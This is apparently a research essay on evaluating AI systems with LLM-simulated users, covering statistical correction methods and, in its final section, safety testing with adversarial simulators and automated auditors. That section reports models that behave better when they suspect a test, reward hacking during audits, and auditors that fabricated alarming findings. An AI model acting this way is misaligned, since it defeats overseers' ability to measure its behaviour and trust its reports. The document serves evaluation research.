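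A correlation of 0.83 still justifies only limited trust. Predicting the real rate from the simulated one leaves an error about 56% as large as the error from guessing the average rate every time. The correlation also comes from the best of several simulators, and with 14 configurations, its 95% interval runs from about 0.53 to 0.94.

Hullman and colleagues draw on work by the economist Jens Ludwig and colleagues to give two conditions under which simulated answers can replace human ones without correction. First, the language model must not have seen the test cases in training, or it will do better on them than on other cases. This is a concern with τ-bench, whose tasks have been public since 2024. Second, the model's errors must not change the quantity being estimated. For a comparison of two systems, this means the average error must be the same for both.

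High accuracy doesn't guarantee the second condition. Hullman and colleagues cite a test in which a model's labels were 90% correct, yet an estimate based on them was off by about 30%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. A one-off check should therefore compare differences between systems as well as user behavior. Li and Ji's survey results also suggest this.

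Random sampling can give validate-then-simulate a stronger statistical basis. If researchers list every case they care about and check a random sample with real people, the simulator's average error on the sample estimates its average error on the whole list. A company can sample its customers' tasks this way, but not the systems it will build next year.

### Prediction-powered inference

The best-known method for correcting each estimate is *prediction-powered inference* (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. Suppose a company draws 5,000 tasks at random from its customers' requests and runs a support system on them with simulated users. The system succeeds on 74%. The company then draws another 200 tasks at random from the same requests and has both simulated users and real customers do them. On these, the system succeeds 72% of the time with simulated users and 60%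 with people. The simulator was 12 points too high where the company could check it, so the corrected estimate is

74% + (60% − 72%) = 62%

In general, with N simulated-only tasks and n tasks that people also did,

corrected estimate = (1/N) Σ f_j + (1/n) Σ (Y_i − f_i)

where f is the simulated result on a task and Y is the human one. The first average runs over the N tasks and the second over the n.

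The method works however inaccurate the simulator is. Because the 200 tasks were chosen at random, the simulator's error on them is, on average, the same as its error on all the tasks. Even with a useless simulator whose users always succeed, the estimate would be 100% + (60% − 100%) = 60%, the same as the human result.

The corrected estimate is valid only if the human study uses a random sample of tasks and a random sample of people from the target population. If the company had given people only easy tasks, on which the simulator's estimate was 4 points too high, the corrected estimate would have been 70%. Testing more people on easy tasks would only have made the company more confident in that wrong number.

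### How many people a simulator is worth

The corrected 62% is hardly more precise than the human result of 60%. Suppose the 200 tasks turned out like this:

| | People succeeded | People failed |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated users succeeded | 108 | 36 |
| Simulated users failed | 12 | 44 |

Simulated and real users had the same result on 152 of the 200 tasks, and their results had a correlation of about 0.5. The human result alone has a margin of error of 6.8 points. Subtracting the full 12 points only reduces the margin to about 6.7 points, because the simulator's randomness adds noise.

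A tuned version does better. In *PPI++* (2023), Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic start from the human result and add only a fraction λ of the adjustment from simulation:

60% + λ × (74% − 72%)

Setting λ to 1 gives the original method, and setting it to 0 ignores the simulation. Here the margin is smallest when λ is about 0.5, which gives an estimate of 61% and a margin of about 6 points.

Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, turn this into a rule for planning. With a correlation of ρ and unlimited simulated runs, n people are worth as much as

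n / (1 − ρ²)

people without the simulation. At a correlation of 0.5, 200 people are worth at most 200 / 0.75, or about 267. With 5,000 simulated runs they are worth about 263, so running 50,000 would add almost nothing. For pass-or-fail results, this is also the limit for any method that uses the same data and is free of systematic error in large samples.

A correlation of 0.5 may be optimistic. In the SimulatorArena data, simulated and human ratings of single conversations had a correlation of between 0.27 and 0.36. At that level, adding simulated ratings to a study of 200 people would make it about as precise as a study of 216 to 230 people. Gains in the social sciences have been similarly small. *The Mixed Subjects Design* (Broska, Howes and van Loon, 2025) treats human responses as the gold standard and a language model's predictions as extra information. Hullman and colleagues report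 that when Broska's team added 100,000 predictions to 10,000 human decisions about moral dilemmas, the result was no more precise than 11,275 human decisions would have given.

Better simulators would help only up to a point, because people's results are partly luck. A perfect simulator would succeed on each task exactly as often as people do. If success rates were spread evenly from 0 to 100% across tasks, one simulated run per task would still have a correlation of only 0.33 with one human attempt. Combining the simulated runs with results from 200 people would then give an estimate as precise as one from 225 people alone. Averaging many runs per task would raise the 225 to 300. If the company had known that the simulator was perfect, the 5,000 runs alone would have been enough, but the correction can't take full advantage of a perfect simulator because it never assumes that the simulator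 is perfect.

With very few people, tuning can make the estimate worse than the plain human average, because the company has to estimate λ from the same small sample. *No Free Lunch* challenges the claim that PPI++ never does worse than ignoring the model. If results follow a bell curve, the tuned estimate beats the plain human average only when the correlation exceeds about 0.24 with 20 people, or 0.07 with 200.

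Researchers who have enough human data to estimate the simulator's error would often do just as well with the human data alone, a possibility Hullman and colleagues raise. Dou and colleagues paid about $11 per human conversation, so the 67 extra people in the example would have cost about $740. Simulated conversations cost up to 3% of that price, so 5,000 of them could cost as much as $1,650. The correction makes more sense when the company has already run the simulation for other reasons, or when the people are doctors rather than crowd workers.

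### Correcting a comparison

To compare systems A and B, the company can randomly assign people to one or the other and correct each system's simulated result separately. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between 60% and 65%, it would need about 1,470 people per system without simulation, or about 1,100 if simulated and real results had a correlation of 0.5. Van Loon and Kanopka, in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, recommend the same general approach for social science, using the model's predictions to supplement a randomised experiment with people rather than replace it.

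If both systems handle the same tasks, the company can compare them task by task, which removes the variation in difficulty. The simulator's usefulness then depends on how well the simulated *difference* between the systems on each task correlates with the human difference. Chen and colleagues point out that this correlation can be much higher or lower than the correlation for either system. A simulator might be good at showing which tasks are hard for everyone but bad at showing which system handles a given task better. Its results for each system would then correlate highly with people's, but a comparison would still need almost as many human participants.

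### Predicting results for a system that people haven't used

PPI requires people to use the system under test. A developer might prefer to learn from earlier systems how simulated results relate to human ones, and apply that to a new system. In *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026), who work at Spotify, work out when this is justified. They treat the simulated result as a *surrogate* for the human one. The term comes from medical trials, where a surrogate such as blood pressure stands in for an outcome that takes longer to observe, such as a heart attack.

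The 200 tasks can serve as an example. People succeeded on 75% of the tasks where simulated users succeeded and on 21% of those where simulated users failed. Suppose a new system succeeds with 84% of simulated users. If the same relation holds, its success rate with people will be

0.84 × 75% + 0.16 × 21% = 66%

The same calculation gives 61% for the old system, which succeeded with 74% of simulated users. The new system's 10-point lead with simulated users therefore becomes a predicted lead of about 5 points with real people.

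This prediction depends on two assumptions. *Surrogacy* means that once we know a user's traits and the simulated result, also knowing which system produced it doesn't help us predict the human result. It fails if two systems do equally well in simulation but one does worse with people because they skim its long answers. *Comparability* means that the relation between simulated and human results is the same where researchers learned it and where they use it. It also requires overlap in simulated results as well as traits.

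In symbols, let W be the system, X the user's traits, Y* the simulated result and Y the human one. The *calibration function* μ(x, y*) is the average human result among users with traits x and simulated result y*, such as the 75% and 21% above. If both assumptions hold, the human difference between systems B and A is

V_H(B) − V_H(A) = E[μ(X, Y*) | W = B] − E[μ(X, Y*) | W = A]

where both averages are over simulated runs.

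The proof starts with an experiment that randomly assigns people to systems. Among people with the same traits, those who got system B are therefore representative, so their average result is what B would achieve with all of them. We then split these people by their simulated result. Under surrogacy, the average human result within each group doesn't depend on the system, so it is μ for both systems. B's average is therefore a weighted average of μ, with weights given by how often each simulated result occurs with B. Comparability lets us use the same μ in the new simulation, and the weights also carry over if the language model, prompt and settings stay the same. Averaging over the users' traits gives B's overall result, and subtracting A's overall result gives the difference between the systems. The proof assumes that both samples have the same mix of traits, though reweighting can correct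 for a known difference.

The simulator doesn't have to produce realistic scores. If it always overstates success in the same way, the calibration function corrects the error. In one artificial dataset that satisfied both assumptions, the true effect was 0.30 and the raw simulated effect averaged about 0.75, but the calibrated estimate was within 0.001 of the truth on average.

### Averaging repeated runs

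A language model can give different results on the same task, and this randomness weakens the calibration. If a system sometimes fails with a simulated user by bad luck, the simulated result is a weaker predictor of how people would do. The fitted relation becomes too flat, and the predicted difference between systems shrinks towards zero.

Persson and colleagues calculate the shrinkage for a relation that is a straight line. If s² is the variance of the simulator's true average among users with the same traits, and v is the variance of a single run around that average, the estimate recovers only a fraction

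R = s² / (s² + v/K)

of the real difference when each case gets K runs. Suppose v is twice s². With one run per case, a real difference of 6 points would appear as 2 points, and with ten runs it would appear as 5. The researchers have to refit the calibration on the averaged results for this to work.

Averaging removes random errors but not errors that the simulator makes every time. When Bean and colleagues' simulated patients chose the wrong course of action, they usually did so every time.

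### A test with newspaper-style headlines

Persson and colleagues tried the method on the archive of Upworthy, a website that tested different headlines for the same article on randomly chosen visitors between 2013 and 2015. They used 417 tests in which one headline was a question and the other wasn't. They had GPT-4o-mini predict each headline's click rate ten times, then fitted calibration functions to other tests in the archive, using the averaged predictions, headline length, the date and the number of headlines in the test.

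| Estimate | Effect of a question on the click rate (percentage points) | Share of the human effect |
|---|---|---|
| Real visitors | −0.116 | – |
| Raw predictions | −0.045 | 39% |
| Straight-line calibration | −0.056 | 48% |
| Gradient-boosted trees | −0.072 | 62% |
| Random forest | −0.079 | 68% |

The raw predictions had the right sign but recovered only 39% of the effect. Persson and colleagues report that the two flexible methods at the bottom of the table closed the gap, meaning that the remaining difference was small enough to be chance. The methods' best estimates still missed about a third of the effect. Some of the improvement may also have come from differences in length between headlines in the same test, and not from GPT-4o-mini.

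The setting favoured comparability because the calibration came from the same website, years and kind of change. GPT-4o-mini also only had to predict a number, so the study doesn't show how well calibration works when a simulated user and a system exchange several messages.

### Can the assumptions be tested?

Researchers can check one consequence of surrogacy using human data from earlier systems. They fit a single calibration function to all the systems together, then apply it to people left out of the fitting. For each system, the predicted average should match the actual average among those people. If the function predicts a 66% success rate for one system but people succeed 54% of the time, and the gap is too large to be explained by chance, then either surrogacy is false or the function fits badly.

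Passing the test is much weaker evidence. On the Upworthy data, the straight-line calibration failed a version of this test that pooled both kinds of headline, and the two flexible methods passed. The random forest passed even though its average prediction was off by 0.079 points, about two-thirds of the effect under study. The test could reliably detect only errors about as large as the effect or larger. Errors common to both kinds of headline cancel when the two are compared, but this test doesn't show whether the errors were common.

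Persson and colleagues also derive a limit on the damage from poor overlap. If no outcome is larger than B in absolute value, and TV_0 and TV_1 are the total variation distances between the old and new data for the two systems, poor overlap can change the estimated difference by at most

2B × (TV_0 + TV_1)

They tried this out by comparing earlier headline tests with later ones. The distances were 0.83 and 0.82, so with B set to 1 the bound was about 3.30. An effect on a click rate must lie between −1 and 1, so two effects can never differ by more than 2, and the bound ruled out nothing. Because click rates are never negative, the bound can be halved to 1.65, but that is still more than a thousand times the human effect. The actual error from this source was at most about 0.013 percentage points. Much of the measured distance came from a general change in click rates over time, which affected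 both kinds of headline alike and so cancelled out in the difference between them.

### When participants differ from customers

PPI assumes that the people in the human study are a random sample of the target population, but volunteers rarely are. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem for ratings of AI systems. Its method allows for participants who differ from the target population, drop out, or fail attention checks. A language model playing a persona also rates each output.

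Their estimate combines two models. One predicts the human result from a person's traits, the content and the persona's rating. The other calculates a weight for each participant, which is larger for kinds of people that the study has too few of. The estimate is

average prediction over the target population + average of [weight × (human result − prediction)] over the participants

The method is called *doubly robust* because it works if either model is good enough. The earlier example of terse customers shows why. Terse users make up 60% of customers, and the system succeeds with 35% of them and 80% of the others, so its true success rate is 53%. Suppose only 20% of participants are terse, and the prediction model wrongly expects 50% success with terse users:

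| Prediction for terse users | Weights | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong (50%) | Right (3 for terse users, 0.5 for others) | 62 − 9 = 53% |
| Right (35%) | Wrong (1 for everyone) | 53 + 0 = 53% |
| Wrong (50%) | Wrong (1 for everyone) | 62 − 3 = 59% |

The last row is also what ordinary PPI would give, because it treats the participants as a random sample.

Guerdan and colleagues tested the doubly robust method on data with deliberately unrepresentative participants. In the one dataset with real human ratings, its 95% confidence intervals contained the true average 86% of the time, compared with about 1% for PPI++. The persona ratings in the main tests were human ratings with added error. Ratings from real language models had a correlation with human ratings of 0.43 for GPT-5 and 0.23 for GPT-4o mini.

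The method still assumes that participants and customers with the same recorded traits would rate the same content alike. If paid volunteers are more patient than customers of the same age and education, and nobody measured patience, the weights can't correct for the difference. The method also corrects only ratings of existing content, so a company that used it on simulated conversations would learn how customers would rate those conversations, but not how they would behave in their own.

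### A new kind of system

The most serious problem for calibration is that developers most want predictions for systems unlike any that people have used. Suppose the new system in the earlier example reaches 84% in simulation by giving customers a long list of steps to carry out themselves. Simulated customers follow every step, but some real ones give up. People then succeed on only 60% of the tasks where simulated users succeed, instead of 75%, and the true success rate is

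0.84 × 60% + 0.16 × 21% = 54%

The calibration predicted 66%, five points better than the old system, when the new one is really about six points worse.

Neither check would have caught this. The surrogacy test uses people's results with earlier systems, where the relation did hold. The overlap bound would even look reassuring, because the simulated results are still passes and failures in fairly similar proportions to before. The bound covers new combinations of traits and simulated results, but not a change in what a simulated pass means for people. User drift can also cause such a change, if the new system leads the language model to play a different kind of customer.

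Persson and colleagues accept this limit. They describe tests on language models as "correct only by assumption", and say that the assumptions are hardest to justify where the method would be most useful. In their example with artificial data, a calibration learned on two old treatments underestimated a new treatment's true effect of 0.72 by 0.14. This example is less convincing than their argument, because the calibration was also off by 0.12 on the old treatments, where the true effect was only 0.30.

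A company with several earlier systems can at least find out how badly calibration fails when systems differ. It can leave out one system at a time, learn from the rest how simulated results relate to human results, and predict the human result for the one it left out. The errors for the most unusual systems are the best guide to the likely error for a new kind of system, though the new system may be even more unusual.

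### What a pilot study should sample

A *pilot* is a small human study that a company runs before it decides whether to release a system. Participants should use the new system, because more data on old systems can't show whether the relation between simulated and real results has changed. If the company wants to know whether the new system is better than the current one, it should randomly assign each participant to one of the two.

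Few companies can pilot every version they build, but simulation can help choose which ones people try. Hullman and colleagues call this approach *simulate-then-validate*. They describe a study in which simulated experiments predicted the right direction for 10 of 12 effects and got two of the smaller ones wrong. If the leading versions have close simulated scores, a company should therefore pilot several of them.

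The company should sample both tasks and people at random from the real population. Some can have a higher chance of selection than others, as long as the company knows those chances. Suppose 10% of customers write in a second language. A simple random sample of 200 customers would include about 20 of them, giving their success rate a margin of error of about 21 points. Recruiting 60 of them and 140 others reduces that margin to about 12 points. If the company then gives the second-language group its true weight of 10%, the margin for the overall result rises only from 6.8 to 7.4 points.

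These extra places should go to groups that may behave differently from the simulator. Seshadri and colleagues found that simulated customers asked questions in 18.8% of their turns, compared with 9.8% for people overall and 4.3% for Nigerian participants. A correction based mainly on Americans might not work for Nigerian customers.

The company should also run simulated users on every task in the pilot, several times each, and finalize the prompt before looking at the human results. Otherwise it may adjust the prompt until the simulator matches those 200 people, and the measured error will be too small. It should record participants who give up, because excluding them leaves out the customers a frustrating system would lose.

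A pilot can be much smaller if it only has to detect a large failure. In the example of the new system, the calibration predicted 66%, but the true figure was 54%. If the change in the relation between simulated and real results were the only source of error in the prediction, a pilot with 100 people would detect the shortfall about 70% of the time, and one with 200 people would detect it about 95% of the time.

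Persson and colleagues suggest choosing the pilot's size by weighing its cost against the cost of a wrong decision. If releasing a worse system would cost a company $50,000 and each participant costs $11, a pilot of 200 people is worth running if it reduces the chance of that mistake by more than 4.4 percentage points. The pilot is more valuable when the new system differs more from the systems used for calibration.

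Their formula combines the pilot with the calibrated estimate by giving more weight to whichever is more precise, which can defeat the pilot's purpose. Suppose calibration puts the new system 5 points ahead with a standard error of 1 point, while the pilot puts it 6 points behind with a standard error of 5. Weighting by precision gives a lead of 4.6 points, so the pilot barely changes the estimate. The calibrated estimate's standard error is small because there were many simulated runs, and it doesn't account for the possibility that the relation has changed. Persson and colleagues also mention the safer option of using the pilot to correct the calibrated estimate, as PPI does.

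## Can simulated users show that a system is safe for real people?

Developers can use simulated users to test conversations that would be too dangerous to test on real people. A company can test a refund assistant on 200 customers because the worst likely outcome is a mishandled refund, but it can't ethically recruit people in a suicidal crisis to find out whether a chatbot makes the crisis worse, or let a chatbot feed someone's delusions to see what happens.

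Rare failures are another reason to simulate. If one conversation in 10,000 goes badly wrong, a developer needs about 30,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. Dou and colleagues paid $11 for each human conversation. At that rate, 30,000 conversations would cost about $330,000, while simulating them would cost less than $10,000.

### Existence, rate and absence

If a chatbot gives a simulated user a harmful reply, a real person who sent the same messages could get one too. The developer still has to check that the released version behaves like the tested one, and that a person could plausibly write those messages.

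To estimate how often real people would get such replies, the developer has to weight the simulated failure rate for each kind of behavior by how common that behavior is among real users, which requires data from real people. Suppose a chatbot fails in 40% of conversations where the user keeps pressing and 1% of the others. If 70% of simulated users keep pressing but only 2% of real users do, the chatbot will fail in about 28% of simulated conversations and 1.8% of real ones.

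The hardest claim to support is that a system has no failures. If 1,000 independent simulated conversations produce no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.3%, because a higher rate would produce that result less than 5% of the time. But this bound applies only to the simulated population.

The 0.3% bound gets weaker when the developer applies it to real people. If every risky behavior is at most 20 times as common among real users as among simulated ones, the real failure rate could be as high as 6%. If 2% of real conversations are unlike anything the simulator produces, the system might fail in all of them. The real rate could then be as high as 2.3% even if the other 98% matched the simulation, which would mean 23,000 failures a day on a service with a million daily conversations. Running another 100,000 simulated conversations would lower the 0.3% bound but would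 not reduce the 2%.

The 1,000 conversations may also contain less information than they seem to. If they come from 50 scenarios run 20 times each, and every run of a scenario gives the same result, the developer effectively has 50 observations, and the bound rises from 0.3% to 5.8%. If the judge misses half of all failures, the bound doubles.

If a developer makes simulated users show more of the dangerous behaviour than real users do, the test is more likely to find any failure that exists, so finding none is more informative. But the measured failure rate is then useless as an estimate for ordinary users.

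### ImpactBench's adversarial users

Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026), in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, used this approach to test whether chatbots support or undermine people's wellbeing. They collected 809 criteria, such as whether a model encourages users to reason for themselves and whether it claims to understand them better than other people do. Each criterion had three scenarios, each with a teenage and an adult version. They tested ten models on both versions of every scenario, for a total of 48,540 conversations.

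Each scenario gives the simulated user a persona, an ordinary goal, and a hidden goal of making the model fail the criterion. It also sets moves for particular turns in a conversation of at most six turns. In one example, a learner can't decide between a design course and a programming course and asks the model to choose. On the third turn, the learner might stress that the enrolment deadline is close. The scenario tests whether the model still invites the learner to weigh the options.

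The models showed the desired behaviour in 68.7% of the conversations that tested for one, and avoided the harmful behaviour in 53.1% of those that tested for one. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues warn that the failure rates don't estimate how often models fail in ordinary use, because the scenarios are stress tests. Their reviewers judged that the simulated user put significant or extreme pressure on the model in 70.9% of a sample of conversations. But the hidden goal may not be the main reason for the failures. In a smaller trial, the failure rate was 39.8% with the adversarial instructions and 35.9% without them, a difference that could be due to chance. Even without those instructions, however, each scenario gave the model an opportunity to fail.

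Individual transcripts are good evidence that failures exist. In one transcript, a simulated student with a deadline asked Claude Sonnet 5 for a thesis and an outline. The model first asked for the student's own ideas, but when the student pressed, it wrote the entire essay. Real students surely send messages like these, so a developer who wants the model to teach has a reason to fix this failure even without knowing how common it is.

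A result with no failures is much weaker evidence. Each model had only six conversations per criterion, one for each version of the three scenarios. A model that passed all six could still have a failure rate of up to 39% on that criterion, even with these same simulated users.

### What the choice of simulator supports

Claude Sonnet 5 played every user. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues chose it from six candidates after five experts, who didn't know which model was which, rated how realistically each one behaved in ten scenarios. It scored 0.42 standard deviations above the average, and the runner-up, Grok 4.3, scored 0.04 above.

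These ratings support the assumption that a person could plausibly write such messages, which is enough for claiming that a failure can occur. They give little support to the assumption that Claude Sonnet 5 reacts to a chatbot as a distressed teenager would, because experts can find a conversation believable even if few teenagers would continue it that way. They give no evidence about how often real people behave like these users. Estimating the failure rate requires simulated users to react as real people would and to show each behavior about as often as real people do. Claiming that there are no failures also requires them to cover what real people do.

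Keeping the simulator fixed helps when comparing models, since they all face the same scenarios and instructions. But the simulator, Claude Sonnet 5, was also one of the ten models under test. So was the judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, and another GPT-5.6 model wrote the scenarios. The two GPT-5.6 models under test ranked first and second overall on both kinds of criteria. They may deserve those places, but the test would be more convincing if the simulator and judge came from companies with no model in the ranking.

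The judge also makes mistakes. It agreed with the majority view of outside experts in 83.3% of cases. That error rate may not matter much when models fail nearly half the time, but it makes automated scores almost useless for measuring rare failures. A judge that wrongly flags 5% of harmless conversations would flag 50 out of 1,000 even if the system were perfectly safe, and people would have to read all 50.

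Some of the criteria may also be flawed. Under one set, which tests whether a model intrudes on the user's planning, every model was judged to show the harmful behaviour in every conversation. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues want to check the criteria and the judgments before blaming the models.

They also tested the models through the companies' developer interfaces, without the instructions, memory and safeguards of a finished product. A product could be safer than its underlying model, or more dangerous. For example, memory could let a chatbot build on months of a user's delusions.

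### Auditors that search for failures

ImpactBench follows prepared scenarios, while *Petri*, an open-source tool that Anthropic released in October 2025, lets a language model improvise more. This model, called the auditor, starts from a short instruction, plays the user, and invents whatever else the scenario needs, including the results of software tools. A judge model then scores the transcript. Anthropic reports that Petri has been part of the safety assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. The current version, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, comes with over 170 starting instructions, and its auditor can return to an earlier point in a conversation and try something else.

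Anthropic has used Petri to look for failures in simulated workplaces where a misbehaving system could plausibly do harm. An auditor that can retry conversations will find more failures the longer it searches, so the number it finds doesn't measure how often the system fails.

A clean audit is strong evidence of safety only if the auditor would probably have found a problem had there been one. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that a new system has a certain dangerous tendency. If the auditor detects such tendencies 70% of the time, a clean audit should lower that estimate to 7%. If the auditor detects them only 20% of the time, a clean audit should lower it only to 17%.

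Researchers can measure the detection rate by planting problems for the auditor to find. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, gave models hidden behaviours and trained auditors to uncover them. With two simple kinds of reward, the auditors learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions they hadn't established, so people need to check a reported failure before relying on it. Rewards based on comparing pairs of investigations worked better. But planted problems may be easier to find than real ones. Rosu and Wang cite other research in which auditing systems largely failed to expose models trained to resist them.

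Automated auditors also often write unrealistic scenarios. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 scenarios and several measures to make audits harder to recognise as tests. In a later experiment, Anthropic gave the auditor instructions, tool descriptions and code from real products instead of having it invent them. In audits for *reward hacking*, where a model exploits flaws in how its work is scored, the audits' win rate in realism comparisons rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the rate of reward hacking did not change significantly. This suggests that the unrealistic details had not been hiding much reward hacking. However, the audits still lost most of the comparisons, and the result might differ for other models or other kinds of misbehaviour.

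### Systems that recognise a test

Realism matters in safety testing partly because a system might behave well only when it detects a test. In a selection diagram, this is a difference between testing and real use in how the system produces its own turns, so reweighting the simulated users can't correct it.

Current models often suspect that they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, describes this trend in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In 96% of runs in one AISI test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being tested, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026).

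The 96% figure is hard to interpret without the corresponding figure for real users. A cautious model might consider whether it is being tested just as often in real conversations, in which case its suspicion wouldn't help it tell tests from real use.

A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time in AISI's testing but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. A developer who searched the transcripts for remarks about testing would miss most of these cases.

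Even when a model correctly recognises a test, it may not have changed its behaviour, just as a driver who notices a speed camera may already have been within the limit. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) applies this distinction to Anthropic's report that 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts scored 6 or higher out of 10 for awareness of being tested, up from 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. A score of 6 means that readings of the model's internal activity linked the awareness to a specific choice, which is stronger evidence than suspicion alone. But as cheema points out, Anthropic offered little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect on the model's behaviour.

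To measure how suspecting a test changes a model's behavior, researchers need to keep the task the same and change only the signs of a test. Comparing conversations where the model suspects a test with those where it doesn't would not isolate this effect, because a scenario that looks artificial may also offer a stronger temptation to misbehave.

An experiment of this kind comes from the online forum LessWrong, by peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*. Two Anthropic models did a task that tempted them to cheat, with or without an added line saying that it was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour:

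| Model | Cheated without the line | Cheated with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The newer model, Fable 5.2, cheated far less when the prompt included a line announcing a test. The author did the work in a couple of days and calls it tentative, and the task was not a conversation with a vulnerable person. The experiment could also understate the difference between tests and real use, because Fable 5.2 may have suspected a test in some runs without the line. Its cheating rate when it suspects nothing could therefore be higher than 34%.

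If a system behaves better when it suspects a test, finding no failures can be much weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Suppose 1,000 simulated conversations produce no failures, but the system suspects a test in 960 of them and always behaves well when it does. Only the other 40 show how it behaves when it doesn't suspect one, and its failure rate in conversations like those could be as high as 7%.

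Chatbot developers could take conversations that real users have agreed to share and cut each one off just before a risky reply. They could then have the system reply to both the original and a copy that an LLM simulator has reworded in its usual style without changing what the user asks. If the system suspects a test less often in the originals but fails equally often in both versions, suspicion probably isn't hiding many failures of that kind. If it suspects a test equally often in both, the comparison can't show whether suspicion is hiding failures.

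A system that suspects it is being tested can also look worse than it is. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues note that a model may misbehave because it has recognised a test and is acting out the behaviour the test seems designed to elicit. Developers still shouldn't dismiss such failures, because a model can be wrong about what is simulated. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that a model had mistaken real people for part of a test.

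### Harm that outlasts the conversation

Some harms appear only after a conversation ends. A person may slowly lose a skill, come to depend on a chatbot for company, or hold a false belief for months. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues acknowledge that a six-turn conversation can't represent these changes, and that passing their criteria doesn't show that users become more independent or healthier. Even short-term harm depends on what people do with a reply. In the medical advice study, for example, people often left out conditions that the model had mentioned.

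Persuasion is one lasting effect that researchers can study directly in real people, because an argument about economic policy is unlikely to hurt anyone. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

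Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that experiments that require people to have a persuasive conversation probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users to have one.

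A simulated test could overstate the danger for the same reason. If the prompt makes every simulated user debate the policy, the test leaves out people who would change the subject or never raise it. The lasting effect across all users depends on how many have such a conversation, how much it changes their opinions, and how much of that change lasts. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that 36% to 42% of the immediate effect of conversations with GPT-4o remained after a month. If a conversation moves opinion by 20 points, 40% of the change lasts, and 5% of users have such a conversation, the average lasting change across all users is 0.4 points.

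A simulator could help show whether a chatbot argues covertly and how strongly. It can't show how much of a change in opinion persists, because a simulated user doesn't exist between conversations and so has no opinion that could fade. A developer could prompt the model to play the same user a month later, but the answer would be another prediction that someone would have to check against real people.

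For other harms, a short simulation may understate the danger. A lonely user might talk with a chatbot every evening for a year, and each conversation could look harmless while the user sees friends less and less. The persuasion experiment found that eight weeks of covert argument had very little cumulative effect, but emotional dependence may build up differently, since the user seeks out the conversations that cause it. To find out, researchers would need to follow real users for months and compare them with similar people who use the chatbot less or not at all, ideally assigning the amount of use at random.
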